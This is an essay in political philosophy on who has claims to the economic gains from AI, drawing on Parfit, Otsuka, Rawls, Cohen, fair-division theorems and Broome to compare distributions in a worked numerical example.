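Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job because her employer now uses an AI company's software. She says that the AI company should share its profits with people like her. The company asks how much it should share, in what form, and how it would then pay for its next model. She can't say, because she doesn't know what the company spends on computing or how much profit it needs to keep its investors, though the company does.

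Geuss discusses a similar exchange between a critic and the directors of the oil company BP. The critic says that the company's policies waste resources and damage the environment. The directors could reply that if they changed course, BP would go bankrupt and Shell would take its place with the same policies. They might be right, given the market they operate in. But if they reject the criticism as unconstructive, they shift the burden of proof to the critic, who then has to find an objection that fits what the directors themselves regard as reasonable to expect of them.

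An AI company could likewise say that if it gave up much of its profit, a less generous rival would outspend it. If this is true, the bookkeeper has a good reason to address her objection to a government instead, or to several acting together, because they can impose the same rule on every company.

The company is also a poor judge of what it can afford to share. Scanlon says that we tend to take a principle's advantages to ourselves more seriously than its possible burdens on others, and that people try hard to avoid admitting that they cannot justify their institutions. So even if only the company has the figures, someone with less to lose should check them.

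This suggests a division of labour. The bookkeeper should say what she objects to and why. The company should disclose what it knows about its costs and profits. A government, which can compel that disclosure and change the rules, should work out what different arrangements would do. Economists can do calculations that a bookkeeper cannot, such as Korinek and colleagues' estimate of the transfer needed to protect cognitive workers' incomes.

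If she says she has a claim, she needs some reason to think a better arrangement exists, but she doesn't need a plan for it. In the running example, each Owner gains 80 units from AI. If the Owners could pass on even one of those units without destroying the rest, some arrangement would be better for the Poor. She could reasonably believe that such an arrangement exists without knowing whether the best one would be a tax, a public stake or a dividend.

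Asking critics what they would do instead still has some value. A legislature needs a proposal to enact, and if everyone waits for someone else to produce one, the existing arrangement stays in place. Geuss agrees that it is generally good to remind people of the question "What is to be done?" He points out that even radical critics who want to abolish the stock market will need some way to supply people with food.

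He also warns against considering a replacement in isolation. The bookkeeper knows more than the company or the government about what she has lost besides her salary, so a good proposal will depend partly on what she tells them.

Her responsibilities also grow as her demands become more detailed. If she says only that the present division is unfair, she does not have to design another. If she campaigns for a law that gives the public a 20 percent stake in every AI company, she should be prepared to discuss how it would affect investment, pensioners who own shares, and workers in other countries. If she rejects a detailed offer that would make her better off, she should be able to say what is wrong with it.

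Suppose the company opens its books and an independent study finds that no feasible arrangement would leave her better off. She then has no claim, though she may still have a complaint, and she was reasonable to ask.

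## People who could not have been better off

The running example assumes that the same people exist in all five distributions, but no real policy keeps that true for long. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, points out that most people would never have been conceived if their parents' lives had gone even slightly differently. A decision about who gets the gains from AI affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so each option would eventually lead to a quite different set of people.

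Suppose a society lets the Owners keep the whole gain. A century later, Maya lives at level 10 while her richest contemporaries live at 100. If the society had shared the gain, her grandparents might never have met, and other people would be alive instead of her. As long as Maya's life is worth living, the decision was not worse for her, so she has no claim to the arrangement her ancestors rejected. She still has a complaint of 90 against the best-off, because that complaint depends only on how she and her contemporaries fare. She can also have claims about later choices, such as whether her own government taxes the rich to raise her to 18, because she would be the one to gain.

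Parfit calls the difficulty such cases raise the Non-Identity Problem, and introduces it with three imagined women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die at 40 instead of 80. Refusing would clearly be wrong, since it would be much worse for the child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will live to 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she ought to wait, but if she doesn't, her child cannot say that waiting would have been better for him.

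Some philosophers argue that Clare would harm her child or violate his rights. Parfit replies with the case of Sarah, whose children would die at 40 no matter when she conceived them. Most of us think it wouldn't be wrong for Sarah to have a child. Clare treats her child just as Sarah treats hers, so if only Clare acts wrongly, it must be because she could easily have had a different child with a longer life, not because of what she does to her child.

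The philosopher David Boonin accepts that an act that is worse for no one cannot be wrong, even if it makes things go much worse. On this view, it is permissible for a rich society to choose a slightly cheaper energy policy that will release toxic waste in 500 years and kill tens of thousands of people, none of whom would have existed under a safer policy. Boonin finds this troubling, but he thinks the other solutions are less plausible. Parfit proposes instead that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could have done something that was worse for nobody, violated no one's rights and had no other moral flaw.

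### Parfit's No Difference View

Parfit also holds the No Difference View, that it makes no moral difference whether bad effects on future people are worse for those particular people. On this view, Clare's reason to wait is as strong as Ruth's reason to take the treatment. Many others hold what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View, on which Clare has a reason to wait, but a weaker one than if waiting would have let the same child live longer.

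The No Difference View fits an *anonymous* assessment of distributions. Otsuka combines this with a *person-tracking* assessment, which also depends on how each individual would have fared in the alternative, and tests the combination with a series of cases. In the first, you are going to adopt twins who will be born in a year. One will be Beth. Your choice determines how long she lives and who the other twin is. All the children would be equally happy and healthy while they lived, so years lived measure each child's lifetime well-being.

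| Case 1 | Ann | Beth | Cathy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Option one | 71 | 50 | never exists | 121 |
| Option two | never exists | 70 | 50 | 120 |

Parfit's view favours option one because that option is better when judged anonymously. The longer of the two lives lasts 71 years instead of 70, and the shorter lasts 50 years in both options.

Otsuka chooses option two. Beth will exist whatever you do, and option one would deprive her of 20 good years. Cathy will die at 50 under option two, but she could not have lived any longer. Ann would have lived to 71 under option one, but Otsuka denies that she has a claim to be brought into existence. If you choose option two, Ann will never exist to object. He thinks Beth's 20 years matter more than the one year lost from the total.

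Beth's objection, which Otsuka calls a complaint, is a claim because it compares how she fares in two distributions. Complaints about inequality would be almost equally strong in the two options, since Beth would be 21 below Ann in option one and Cathy would be 20 below Beth in option two. Like Maya, Cathy would have a complaint about inequality in option two but no claim to option one.

Including Cathy in the case rules out other explanations for giving Beth the extra years. Without her, the choice would be between Ann living to 71 and Beth to 50, or Beth alone living to 70. Otsuka would still give Beth the extra years, but someone might agree with him only because she sees no reason to create an extra person, dislikes a large inequality or thinks that 50 years is too short a life. With Cathy in the second option, both options contain two people, a similar gap and one life of 50 years, so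 these considerations no longer explain the choice.

### How a third option changes the answer

Otsuka then adds another option and another possible child, Dana.

| Case 5 | Ann | Beth | Cathy | Dana | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Option one | 71 | 50 | never exists | never exists | 121 |
| Option two | never exists | 70 | 50 | never exists | 120 |
| Option three | never exists | never exists | 69 | 50 | 119 |

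If you choose option one, Beth can say she would have lived 20 years longer under option two. If you choose option two, Cathy can say she would have lived 19 years longer under option three. Nobody can make such a claim if you choose option three, because Cathy lives as long as she could have and Dana exists in no other option. So if our only aim were to avoid such claims, we would choose the option with the lowest total.

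Otsuka goes back to option one. Option three would not give Beth her missing years, because she would never exist. Option two would give them to her, but Cathy would then have a claim almost as strong as Beth's. Since claims do not settle the matter, he chooses the option that is best when judged anonymously.

In general, he thinks a person's claims are often strong enough to outweigh anonymous considerations if she will exist whatever we choose. If her existence depends on our choice, her claims count for much less and almost never outweigh those considerations. Beth exists under both options in Case 1, but in Case 5 she exists only if we do not choose option three.

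Otsuka explains why an extra option should weaken a claim by imagining a government that must build an airport either southwest or southeast of a city. People near the chosen site will suffer severely, people near the other site will suffer moderately, and villagers due south will suffer moderately either way. If the government chooses the southwest, the southeastern and southern villagers suffer equally, but Otsuka thinks the southeasterners have a weaker objection because a reasonable alternative would have been much worse for them. Similarly, Beth's 50 years under option one are a large benefit compared with never existing.

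Only reasonable alternatives weaken a claim in this way. Otherwise, we could weaken Beth's claim in Case 1 by adding an option that nobody should consider, such as creating two other children who would live to 30 and 20.

On this view, option two beats option one when they are the only options, but loses to it when we add a third that Otsuka does not choose. Adler's derivation of the prioritarian formula rules out such reversals. Otsuka replies that option one is not the same option in the two cases, because Beth's claim against it is stronger in Case 1. This makes his view consistent, but we then cannot know how strong a person's claim is until we have decided which alternatives are reasonable.

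Otsuka also considers a long sequence of options. In the first, one person lives to 70 and another to 50. Each further option replaces the longer-lived person with someone new, gives the other person almost 20 more years, and makes both the longer and the shorter life a hundredth of a year shorter than in the previous option. Each step looks worthwhile, because it shortens the two lives by only about a week in total and satisfies a claim to nearly 20 years. But after 4,900 steps, one person lives to 21 and the other to 1. Otsuka replies that we should look at all the options together. Every option except the last leaves someone with an equally large claim, so claims give us no reason to prefer any of the later ones among these to the first, and the last option is clearly worse than the first.

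### Can a possible person have a claim?

Otsuka's verdict in Case 1 depends on denying that Ann has a claim to exist. Adler would grant her that claim, because he extends his theory to people who exist in only one outcome. He finds it plausible that if Ann exists and has a good life, this is better for her than never existing. This does not imply that never existing would be worse for her, since there would then be nobody for it to be worse for. To measure her claim, he assigns never existing the same value as a life that is exactly as good for a person as not existing, which we can set at zero.

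Ann, Beth and Cathy are then at 71, 50 and 0 in option one, and at 0, 70 and 50 in option two. It doesn't matter in Adler's theory who is at which level, so we can reorder option two's levels as 70, 50 and 0. Option one is at least as good at every position and better at the top, so it is better. Beth's claim to another 20 years still counts, but so does Ann's claim to 71. Adler therefore reaches the No Difference View from a theory that is entirely about individuals' gains and losses.

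Adler argues that such a theory needs the comparison with non-existence. Without it, nobody would have a claim favoring either a world of people with wonderful lives or a world with the same number of different people with terrible lives, so the theory could not rank the first world above the second. He finds this too counterintuitive to believe.

But with the comparison, and if we can measure well-being numerically, his theory implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This holds that for any population with very good lives, there is a better outcome in which a much larger population has lives barely worth living. Suppose that 10 people are at 100:

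1. Adding 1,990 people at zero makes the outcome neither better nor worse, since their lives are exactly as good for them as not existing.
2. Spreading the same total equally puts all 2,000 people at 0.5. We can do this through a series of Pigou-Dalton transfers, so the outcome improves.
3. Raising everyone from 0.5 to 1 improves it again, by the Pareto principle.

So on this theory, 2,000 people at level 1 are better than 10 people at level 100. This holds even if the 2,000 are all new people, because it doesn't matter who is at which level. Adler considers this conclusion an important drawback, though he notes that several population ethicists now think we should accept it or at least not treat it as fatal to the theory. Otsuka can resist it more easily because he thinks we have no duty to create more and more happy people.

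### When we do not know who will exist

In *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012), Otsuka gives claims to people who might exist, and weights those claims partly by how likely the people are to exist. *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2016) adapts a case from that article. A couple will have one child, who is equally likely to be a girl or a boy. You can help them move to a place where the child will be at 60 either way, or to one where a girl would be at 40 and a boy at 80.

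Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think you should clearly choose the first place. The usual egalitarian concern about inequality between people can't explain why, because only one of the two children will ever exist. Prioritarianism can, since raising a girl from 40 to 60 matters more than raising a boy from 60 to 80. But the standard version treats this case the same as one in which a single child faces both possible futures. Suppose that child would be at either 40 or 82 in the second place. Her expected well-being there is 61, so we could justify the risk to her as in her own interests. We could not offer that justification to a girl at 40 if only a boy could have had the better future.

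Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey therefore apply egalitarian principles to a combination of how well off a person ends up and how well off she could expect to be given that she exists. Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, argues that this can favour an option that is certain to lead to a worse life. In his example, a doctor's patient has a 55 percent chance of having a condition that would lead her to have Cat, at a well-being level of 1. Otherwise, she will have Dan, at 81. The doctor can instead ensure that she has Cat in either case, but Cat's level will then be 0 if the patient has the condition and 80 if she does not. Doing nothing leads to a better life whether or not the patient has the condition. Yet on Nebel's version of the formula, intervening scores 42 and doing nothing scores 41.6, because intervening gives Cat much better prospects.

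Nebel's alternative is person-affecting prioritarianism, which gives priority to people's claims rather than to low levels of well-being as such. A person has a claim against our choice if she would have fared better under an alternative and our choice did not maximize her expected well-being conditional on her existence. Her claim is stronger the more she loses and the worse off she is. On this view, we should choose the option with the weakest claims against it, taking into account how likely those claims are to arise. If nobody would have a claim, we should choose the impartially best option.

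This gives the right answer about the couple, because a girl at 40 who could have been at 60 has a stronger claim than a boy at 60 who could have been at 80. But the priority disappears when nobody could have been better off. In another of Nebel's cases, one of two people will exist, with equal chances. Under the safe option, whoever exists would be at 49. Under the risky option, the first person would be at 0 and the second slightly above 98. The choice also changes which of them is born, so whoever exists would not have existed under the other option and could not have been better off. Nebel chooses the risky option for its higher expected well-being. A prioritarian who adds up square roots of well-being would choose the safe option, because its expected score is 7 and the risky option's is about 5.

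Nebel's rule would also select option three in Otsuka's Case 5, the only option that nobody has a claim against. Nebel allows that supporters of his view might, like Otsuka, let the goodness of an outcome outweigh claims in some cases, or might recognise a separate objection to being worse off than others.

O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off*, defends an egalitarian answer to the kind of case Otsuka raised, in which only one of two possible people will ever exist. He argues that it can matter that someone is worse off than a person who merely could have existed, because egalitarians are fundamentally concerned with avoiding arbitrary inequalities, not just inequalities between people who exist at the same time. On this view, in the example of the couple, it would matter that a girl was at 40 when a boy would have been at 80. Nebel denies that this is unfair to her,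 since he thinks only inequalities between actual people are objectionable.

If O'Brien's idea also applies when there is no uncertainty, Maya could object that she is worse off than the people who would have lived in a society that shared its gains. She would be comparing herself with other people, as she would in a complaint, but those people would belong to another distribution.

### A fund for the living or for later generations

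Suppose a public fund owns shares in AI companies and can follow one of two policies. If it paid out everything to people now living, their welfare level would be 14, and that of an equally large population a century from now would be 10. If it kept its capital, people now living would be at 12 and the later population at 20. The later population would consist of different people under each policy.

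Everyone alive now has a claim to the 2 extra units they would get from spending. The later people who would be at 10 if the fund spends have no claim against that decision, because they would not have existed if it had saved. Under Nebel's rule, the fund should therefore spend the money, unless the goodness of the outcome can outweigh claims. Complaints about inequality also favour spending if they can hold between generations, because spending would leave a gap of 4 between the two populations instead of 8.

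Parfit and Adler would favour saving because it is better at both positions, with levels of 20 and 12 against 14 and 10 for spending. Otsuka would give extra weight to people now living, but his view probably favours saving too. In Case 1, a claim to 20 years outweighed a total that was larger by only one year. Here, a claim to 2 units would have to outweigh a total that is larger by 8 for each pair of people.

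People alive a century from now can have claims about how the fund treats them, whichever policy it chooses. If the fund has kept its capital but the trustees at that time pay only half the population, the other half will have a claim to a share, because they will already exist and could be better off.

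## Better off than what? Choosing the comparison

Most people alive today will exist whichever AI policy their government adopts, so they can ask whether a given policy leaves them better or worse off. The answer depends on the *baseline*, the distribution we compare with the actual one to decide who has gained and who has lost. The table shows how each person in the running example fares relative to three baselines.

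| Baseline | Change in Unshared AI | Change in Shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Owner +80, Worker 0, Poor 0 | Owner +65, Worker +7, Poor +8 |
| Equal without AI | Owner +85, Worker 0, Poor −5 | Owner +70, Worker +7, Poor +3 |
| Heavily shared AI | Owner +60, Worker −15, Poor −15 | Owner +45, Worker −8, Poor −7 |

Nobody loses from Unshared AI compared with No AI, but each Poor person loses 5 compared with Equal without AI. The third baseline is the best feasible result for the worst-off, which is Heavily shared AI if all five distributions are feasible. Even under Shared AI, each Poor person has 7 less than under Heavily shared AI, although she is better off than in either society without AI.

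### The world without AI

The first baseline isolates the effect of the technology, so it suits questions about compensation. If a Poor person would have been at 10 without AI too, AI has not harmed her. We can also use this baseline without deciding what anyone ought to have had.

The world would have changed even without AI, so comparing people's lives with that world is different from comparing them with the past. Suppose a bookkeeper's pay would have risen by 10 percent over five years without AI, but rises by only 4 percent with it. She is richer than she was, but poorer than she would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues accordingly compare their scenarios with a projected economy without AI. Nobody will ever observe that economy, so people can go on disagreeing about what it would have been like.

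A more serious problem is that using this baseline means accepting the existing inequality between the Owners, who are at 20 in No AI, and the Poor, who are at 10. Rawls objected to measuring mutual advantage in this way. According to Otsuka's (2025) draft paper *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls thought that if luck has made property very unequal, past injustice gives some people more bargaining power than others and taints whatever they gain from that power.

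The baseline also permits almost any outcome. Unshared AI, Shared AI and Heavily shared AI all leave everyone at least as well off as No AI, so we can't use the baseline to choose between them.

### Equal shares

Rawls prefers to start from equal division. If citizens are equals who produce things together, none of them begins with a right to more than the others, and anyone who ends up below an equal share can ask why. Unshared AI fails this test because it leaves the Poor at 10 instead of 15.

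But there is more than one equal division. Without AI, an equal share is 15. If people could divide the total of 125 in Unshared AI equally, an equal share would be 41.7, which is more than even the Owners get in Heavily shared AI. Rawls uses a low figure because he assumes that people would have little reason to train or use their skills if taxes removed every difference in income. His baseline therefore includes a prediction about how people would respond to equality.

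In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that we don't need to identify the equal arrangement that serves as this baseline, and that gains from it may be largely impossible to estimate. He treats equal division as a moral starting point.

Defenders of private property will reject that starting point. They will ask why we should count from 15 instead of 20 if the Owners came by their extra 5 units in No AI fairly.

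### The best result for the worst-off

The third baseline depends on which options are available, regardless of who had what before. It fits the view that a government has let the Poor down if it chose a policy that puts them at 18 when it could have put them at 25.

But every group can make this kind of comparison, and no distribution gives all three their best result. An Owner's best feasible result is 100, for example, so he is 60 short of it in Heavily shared AI. Nozick made a similar point against Rawls. If the less talented can say that they will cooperate only if they get as much as possible, he asked, why can't the more talented say the same?

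To use this baseline, we therefore need a reason to put the worst-off first. Rawls's *difference principle* puts them first by allowing inequalities in income and wealth only if they make the least advantaged as well off as possible. It applies only after society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Applied to well-being in the running example, it selects Heavily shared AI.

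Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, points out an ambiguity in Rawls's statements of the principle. Some of them allow an inequality only if it helps the worst-off, while others also allow one that does them no harm. The difference would matter if sharing were impossible and society had to choose between No AI and Unshared AI. The more generous version, which Cohen adopts, would let the Owners have their gain, but the narrower version would not.

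### Rawls's curve

Rawls defends the principle with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the income and wealth of the more advantaged group, and the vertical axis shows those of the less advantaged. Each point on the curve results from a different rate of redistributive tax. The running example fits this graph if we suppose that a tax heavy enough to make everyone equal would stop anyone from developing AI.

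| Point | Meaning | Example | Owners | Poor | Average, with Workers |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| O | Equal division | Equal without AI | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| D | Best for the less advantaged | Heavily shared AI | 40 | 25 | 31.7 |
| B | Highest average | Shared AI | 85 | 18 | 41.7 |
| F | Best for the more advantaged | Unshared AI | 100 | 10 | 41.7 |

B stands for the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and F for "feudal". The fit is imperfect, because in Rawls's graph the average declines from B to F, and even F leaves the less advantaged better off than O.

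Rawls imagines people starting at O and moving along the curve as the tax falls. Both groups gain until they reach D, so stopping earlier would be irrational. Beyond D, the more advantaged can gain only if the less advantaged lose. Rawls thinks that by agreeing to stop at D, the more advantaged show reciprocity, a willingness to benefit only on terms that benefit others too.

Otsuka argues that this reasoning works only because Rawls moves along the curve from left to right. A society can adopt any tax rate without first trying all the higher ones, so we can compare O directly with B. Everyone gains from that move too. In the running example, each Owner gains 70, each Worker 7 and each Poor person 3. If we had moved to B first, a further move to D would leave each Owner 45 worse off, so by the same reasoning we should stay at B. Mutual gain from equality therefore supports both B and D and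 gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

An example from Cohen has the same structure. Two brothers in New York are at levels 6 and 5. In Chicago they would be at 10 and 6, and in Boston at 8 and 7. Both would gain from either move. If the better-off brother proposes Chicago, he can truthfully say that his brother will benefit, but Cohen thinks this would be a thin kind of fraternity.

Otsuka still accepts the difference principle, but for a different reason. In Heavily shared AI, an Owner already has 15 more than a Poor person. Moving to Shared AI would give him 45 more and leave her with 7 less. Otsuka asks how anyone could justify this to her, when she would have less than the Owner in either case.

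Her objection combines a complaint with a claim. Her complaint alone would favour Equal without AI, where there is no gap. Her claim alone faces a competing claim from the Owner, who has more at stake. Together, they give her a reason to object to Shared AI that the Owner cannot match.

The strength of this argument depends on the shape of the curve. If moving from D to B made the less advantaged barely worse off and the others much better off, the balance might favour B. Otsuka assumes that real economies are not like that, and concludes that the difference principle is not a fundamental principle of justice.

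The argument is also harder to make when different people are worst off under each option. Otsuka imagines a country that can specialise in information technology and follow the difference principle, or specialise in industry and aim for the highest average. Mechanics would earn $50,000 under the first option and $100,000 under the second, while mathematically gifted people would earn $75,000 and $40,000. The mechanics have more at stake, but the first option has a higher lowest income and a smaller gap between the groups. On balance, Otsuka favours the first. AI may create similar choices, because different ways of developing it would make different people's skills scarce.

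### When the better-off rule out the better option

In the running example, heavy sharing shrinks the total only because the Owners invest less or move their capital abroad. If they did neither, equal division would put everyone at 41.7, which is better for all three groups than Heavily shared AI. An Owner might still hold back, because heavy taxes would leave him little of what his own investment added.

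Cohen asks whether people can justify an inequality by pointing to losses that they themselves would cause. His example is the British government's decision in 1988 to cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Its defenders could argue as follows:

1. Inequalities are justified when they make the worst-off better off.
2. When the top rate is 40 percent, talented rich people produce more than they would at 60 percent, and the worst-off benefit.
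3. The government should therefore not raise the rate to 60 percent.

Cohen does not dispute the second step. He asks what happens when a rich person presents the argument to a poor one, and compares this to a kidnapper's argument. The kidnapper says that children should be with their parents, and that he will not return this child unless the parents pay, so they should pay. Both premises may be true and the parents may be wise to pay, but the kidnapper cannot use the argument to justify himself, because he himself makes the second premise true.

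Cohen does not think that high earners are as bad as kidnappers. His point is that they too can be asked to justify the choice on which their argument depends. He lists three possible outcomes, from best to worst for the poor:

- The rich work as hard as they do now and pay 60 percent.
- They work as hard as they do now and pay 40 percent.
- They work less and pay 60 percent.

When the rich warn that a higher tax would lead to the third outcome, they leave out the first, which they could bring about by working as hard as before.

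Cohen accepts that his criticism does not apply in two kinds of case. Some people are bluffing and would work just as hard after a tax rise, so the second step of their argument is false. Others do such gruelling work that high pay only makes up for the burden, so they are not better off than everyone else. In what he calls the standard case, the rich would work less after a tax rise, even though they would still be much better off than others if they kept working as hard.

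The warning that taxing AI will slow it down has the same form. An economist who gives it is making a prediction that a government should check, but a founder who gives it is partly stating his own intentions. The people who would lose can therefore ask him why he would build less if he would still be far richer than they are. He could reply that he deserves his fortune or has a right to it, but that is a different argument, which he would have to defend separately.

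Cohen discusses only people who earn a lot through talent and leaves aside returns on capital, so applying his argument to AI investors extends it. A return that compensates an investor for the risk of losing her money is similar to extra pay for hard work. Cohen's question applies more naturally to returns beyond that.

Cohen therefore distinguishes two readings of the difference principle. On the *lax* reading, an inequality is necessary if the worst-off would have less without it, given how self-interested people will behave. On the *strict* reading, it is necessary only if the worst-off would have less without it whatever people chose to do. He imagines a doctor who could earn £40,000 but would need only about £15,000 to do the job without special hardship. Cohen asks how she can insist on the other £25,000 if she sincerely believes that inequalities must not harm the badly off.

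He concludes that, by the strict standard, laws alone cannot make a society just. The society also needs an ethos, a shared sense of what people may reasonably expect to be paid. He does not think people would have to consider the poor in every economic decision, because they would have absorbed the ethos and usually follow it without reflection.

The two readings give a Poor person in Shared AI different baselines. She is 7 short of what a government could achieve given how the Owners would respond, and 23.7 short of an equal share of the total that would exist if the Owners did not hold back.

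*Attribution fallacy, incentives, and income inequality* describes this as a frustrating position for critics, who have diagnosed an injustice but can do little about it, and argues that it concedes too much. Cohen also gives a reason to look further. He thinks that the further back we trace why an option is not feasible, the more often we find that somebody's choice ruled it out. His example is a public hospital that sells better treatment to rich patients and uses the money to improve care for everyone. This helps the poor, but only because incomes were already unequal. An AI company that funds a free service by selling a better one to rich customers could defend itself in the same way, and the same reply would apply.

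### What the Owners can say in reply

The Owners might say that morality allows everyone to give some extra weight to their own interests. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls this an agent-centred prerogative. Cohen accepts it, but he doubts that a modest prerogative could justify the extremes of wealth and poverty in the Britain of his day. In the running example, it might justify the Owners having somewhat more than the Poor, but it is much harder to see how it could justify the Owners having 85 while the Poor have 18.

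Other defenders of Rawls think that individuals need no such excuse. Lloyd argues in *Reciprocity Self Interest and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness* that Cohen misunderstands Rawls's aims. In her view, citizens of Rawls's just society may decide how to work and invest according to their own interests and values. If that is right, the Poor have no claim to more than they would get in Heavily shared AI, because that is the best that just institutions could achieve for them.

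Another reply is that some people may be unable to do their best work without the prospect of great wealth. Scheffler mentions a runner who needs competition to run his fastest. Cohen admits that he has not ruled out this possibility, but he notes that the runner wants to do well or to beat others, and neither requires a large income. Whether leading AI researchers are more like the runner or like people who work for the money is an empirical question.

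A single founder can also say that his choice makes little difference. The blog discussion *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) suggests that in a society of millions, people may reasonably treat the effects of incentives as facts beyond their control, and that it may be too much to ask someone to make large sacrifices while others like him grow rich. Cohen replies that a member of a large band of kidnappers could also say that his leaving would make little difference, and that this would not justify what he does.

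Companies can also argue that they would lose out to less generous rivals. A rule that binds every company would prevent this, as in the case of the bookkeeper who lost her job.

That answer works only where the rule applies, and capital can move abroad. Cohen discusses the "gnomes of Zurich", the foreign bankers whom British governments in the 1960s felt they had to placate. Nobody thought it appropriate to ask them to justify themselves, because they were not members of British society. A small country that wants to tax AI may likewise have to take the reactions of foreign investors as a given. In that case, heavily shared AI could really be the best the country can do.

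The Owners in the running example belong to the same society as the Poor, so they cannot use this defence when they move their own money. Cohen's example is British academics who argue for higher pay by warning that "Academics will go abroad", when many of them mean that they themselves will go. He leaves open how far a community extends. If it includes everyone on Earth, as some people think, foreign investors must justify their choices to the Poor too.

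### Must everyone gain when the total grows?

Many people would accept great fortunes as long as AI left nobody worse off. Economists who study fair division, or how to divide goods between people who want different things, call a similar condition *resource monotonicity*. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) states it as "more manna should not hurt anyone", where manna means a stock of goods to be shared. The condition is very weak. If we treat AI as an addition to the stock, moving from No AI to Unshared AI satisfies it, because nobody loses.

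Even so, it conflicts with other reasonable conditions. Moulin and Thomson (1988), in *Can everyone benefit from growth?*, prove that no rule for dividing goods always satisfies all three of the following:

1. *Pareto optimality*: no other feasible division would make someone better off and nobody worse off.
2. *Resource monotonicity*: when the total stock grows, everyone ends up at least as well off as before.
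3. *Equal-division lower bound*: everyone is at least as well off as she would be with an equal share of every good.

They also show that the first two conditions conflict with a different third condition, *no domination*, which forbids giving one person at least as much of every good as another and more of at least one. The survey *Fair Allocation Rules* states this result precisely for private goods. It holds even if we consider only preferences that are strictly monotonic (people always want more of each good), convex (they like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either) and homothetic (doubling both bundles does not change which one they prefer).

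An example shows how the first version of the conflict arises. Ann and Ben share a stock of computing power and expert labour. Ann needs 2 units of computing and 1 of labour for each unit of well-being, while Ben needs 1 of computing and 2 of labour. The table shows how they would fare with equal shares of both goods.

| Computing | Labour | Ann with equal shares | Ben with equal shares |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
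| 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 24 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose a rule satisfies all three conditions.

1. With 24 units of computing and 12 of labour, the rule must put Ann at 6 or higher and Ben at 3 or higher. Those levels already use all the labour, since 6 + (2 × 3) = 12. Ben must therefore be at exactly 3.
2. With 12 units of computing and 24 of labour, Ann must be at exactly 3 for the same reason.
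3. With 12 units of each, Ben cannot be above 3, or he would lose when computing doubled. Ann cannot be above 3, or she would lose when labour doubled.
4. But with 12 units of each, both of them could be at 4. Ann would take 8 units of computing and 4 of labour, and Ben would take 4 of computing and 8 of labour. Leaving them both at 3 is therefore not Pareto optimal, so no rule can satisfy all three conditions.

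We can also think of this in terms of trade. When there are 12 units of each good, Ann and Ben can start with equal shares and swap 2 units of Ben's computing for 2 units of Ann's labour, which brings them both to 4. When computing doubles, Ann no longer needs Ben's, so she keeps her labour and he falls back to 3. AI could similarly harm people who make a living by selling something it makes abundant.

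According to the survey, the conflict remains even if we lower the guarantee from an equal share, so that each person need only be as well off as she would be with some small fixed percentage of the total stock. If we drop the guarantee altogether, some rules satisfy the first two conditions. One such rule sets each person's well-being at zero when she has nothing, then raises everyone's equally as far as possible. Under this rule, Ann and Ben would both stay at 4 when computing doubled, but Ann could object that an equal share of the goods would have put her at 6.

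The theorem's proof relies on goods that people need in nearly fixed proportions, as Ann and Ben do, so it does not show that growth must hurt someone in every economy. If people can easily replace one good with another, a rule that gives everyone equal shares and lets them trade at market prices can satisfy all three conditions. Equal division also satisfies all three if there is only one good and its total does not depend on how people divide it.

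The theorem's second condition uses how people fared before the growth as its baseline, while its third uses an equal share of what there is now. A society that promises AI will leave nobody worse off may have to let some people fall below the level an equal share would give them. If it guarantees that level instead, it may have to let some people lose from growth.

Growth may also fail to benefit everyone over time. Xu and Yoshihara (2025) examine the hope, named after the economist John Hicks, that if a society keeps adopting efficient policies, everyone will eventually be better off than at the start. In a simple model with overlapping generations, they show that markets with technological progress unavoidably leave some people worse off, as do a broad class of other ways to allocate resources over time. Even a government that promises only that nobody will end up worse off than at the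 start therefore cannot rely on efficient growth alone.

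## What gives a person a claim on AI gains, and who is counted

In the arguments so far, anyone with an interest in being better off has a claim, whatever she has done and whoever made the money. Many people who want a share of the gains say more specifically that AI companies owe it to them. They may have written the text that models learn from, paid for the research behind the models, borne the risks or lost their jobs.

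John Broome's theory of fairness deals with debts of this kind. Someone has an *owed share*, which Broome calls a claim, if others have a duty to her in particular to give her some of a good. An interest in the good is not enough. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook her dinner. Anyone's onion would do, but perhaps only a neighbour she has helped owes her one.

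### Fairness as proportion

Broome holds that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate this with two examples. In the first, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. If he gives them 10 and 30, each receives half of what he is owed. In the second, Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three days, and the project is now worth 20. Beta's claim is three times as strong as Anna's, so the fair division is 5 for Anna and 15 for Beta.

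Abram and Benvolio are creditors who can demand only fixed sums, while Anna and Beta are partners who would receive more if the project were worth more. Similarly, what writers can demand from AI companies grows with the profits if the writers are partners, but not if they are creditors.

On Broome's theory, Romeo would be just as fair if he gave Abram 5 and Benvolio 15, or gave them both nothing, because fairness concerns only how well he treats one compared with the other. Paying what he can is a separate moral requirement, which Wintein and Heilmann make part of fairness. For Broome, an AI company that paid no writers would treat them fairly relative to one another but would still fail to pay its debts.

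We may not know how strong each person's claim is. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the strengths of claims when the good is indivisible and fairness requires a weighted lottery, and they conclude that fairness does not require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Sharadin replies that this objection does not undermine Broome's account. A standard can be correct even if we cannot measure exactly how far we meet it, but a government still needs numbers to send out payments.

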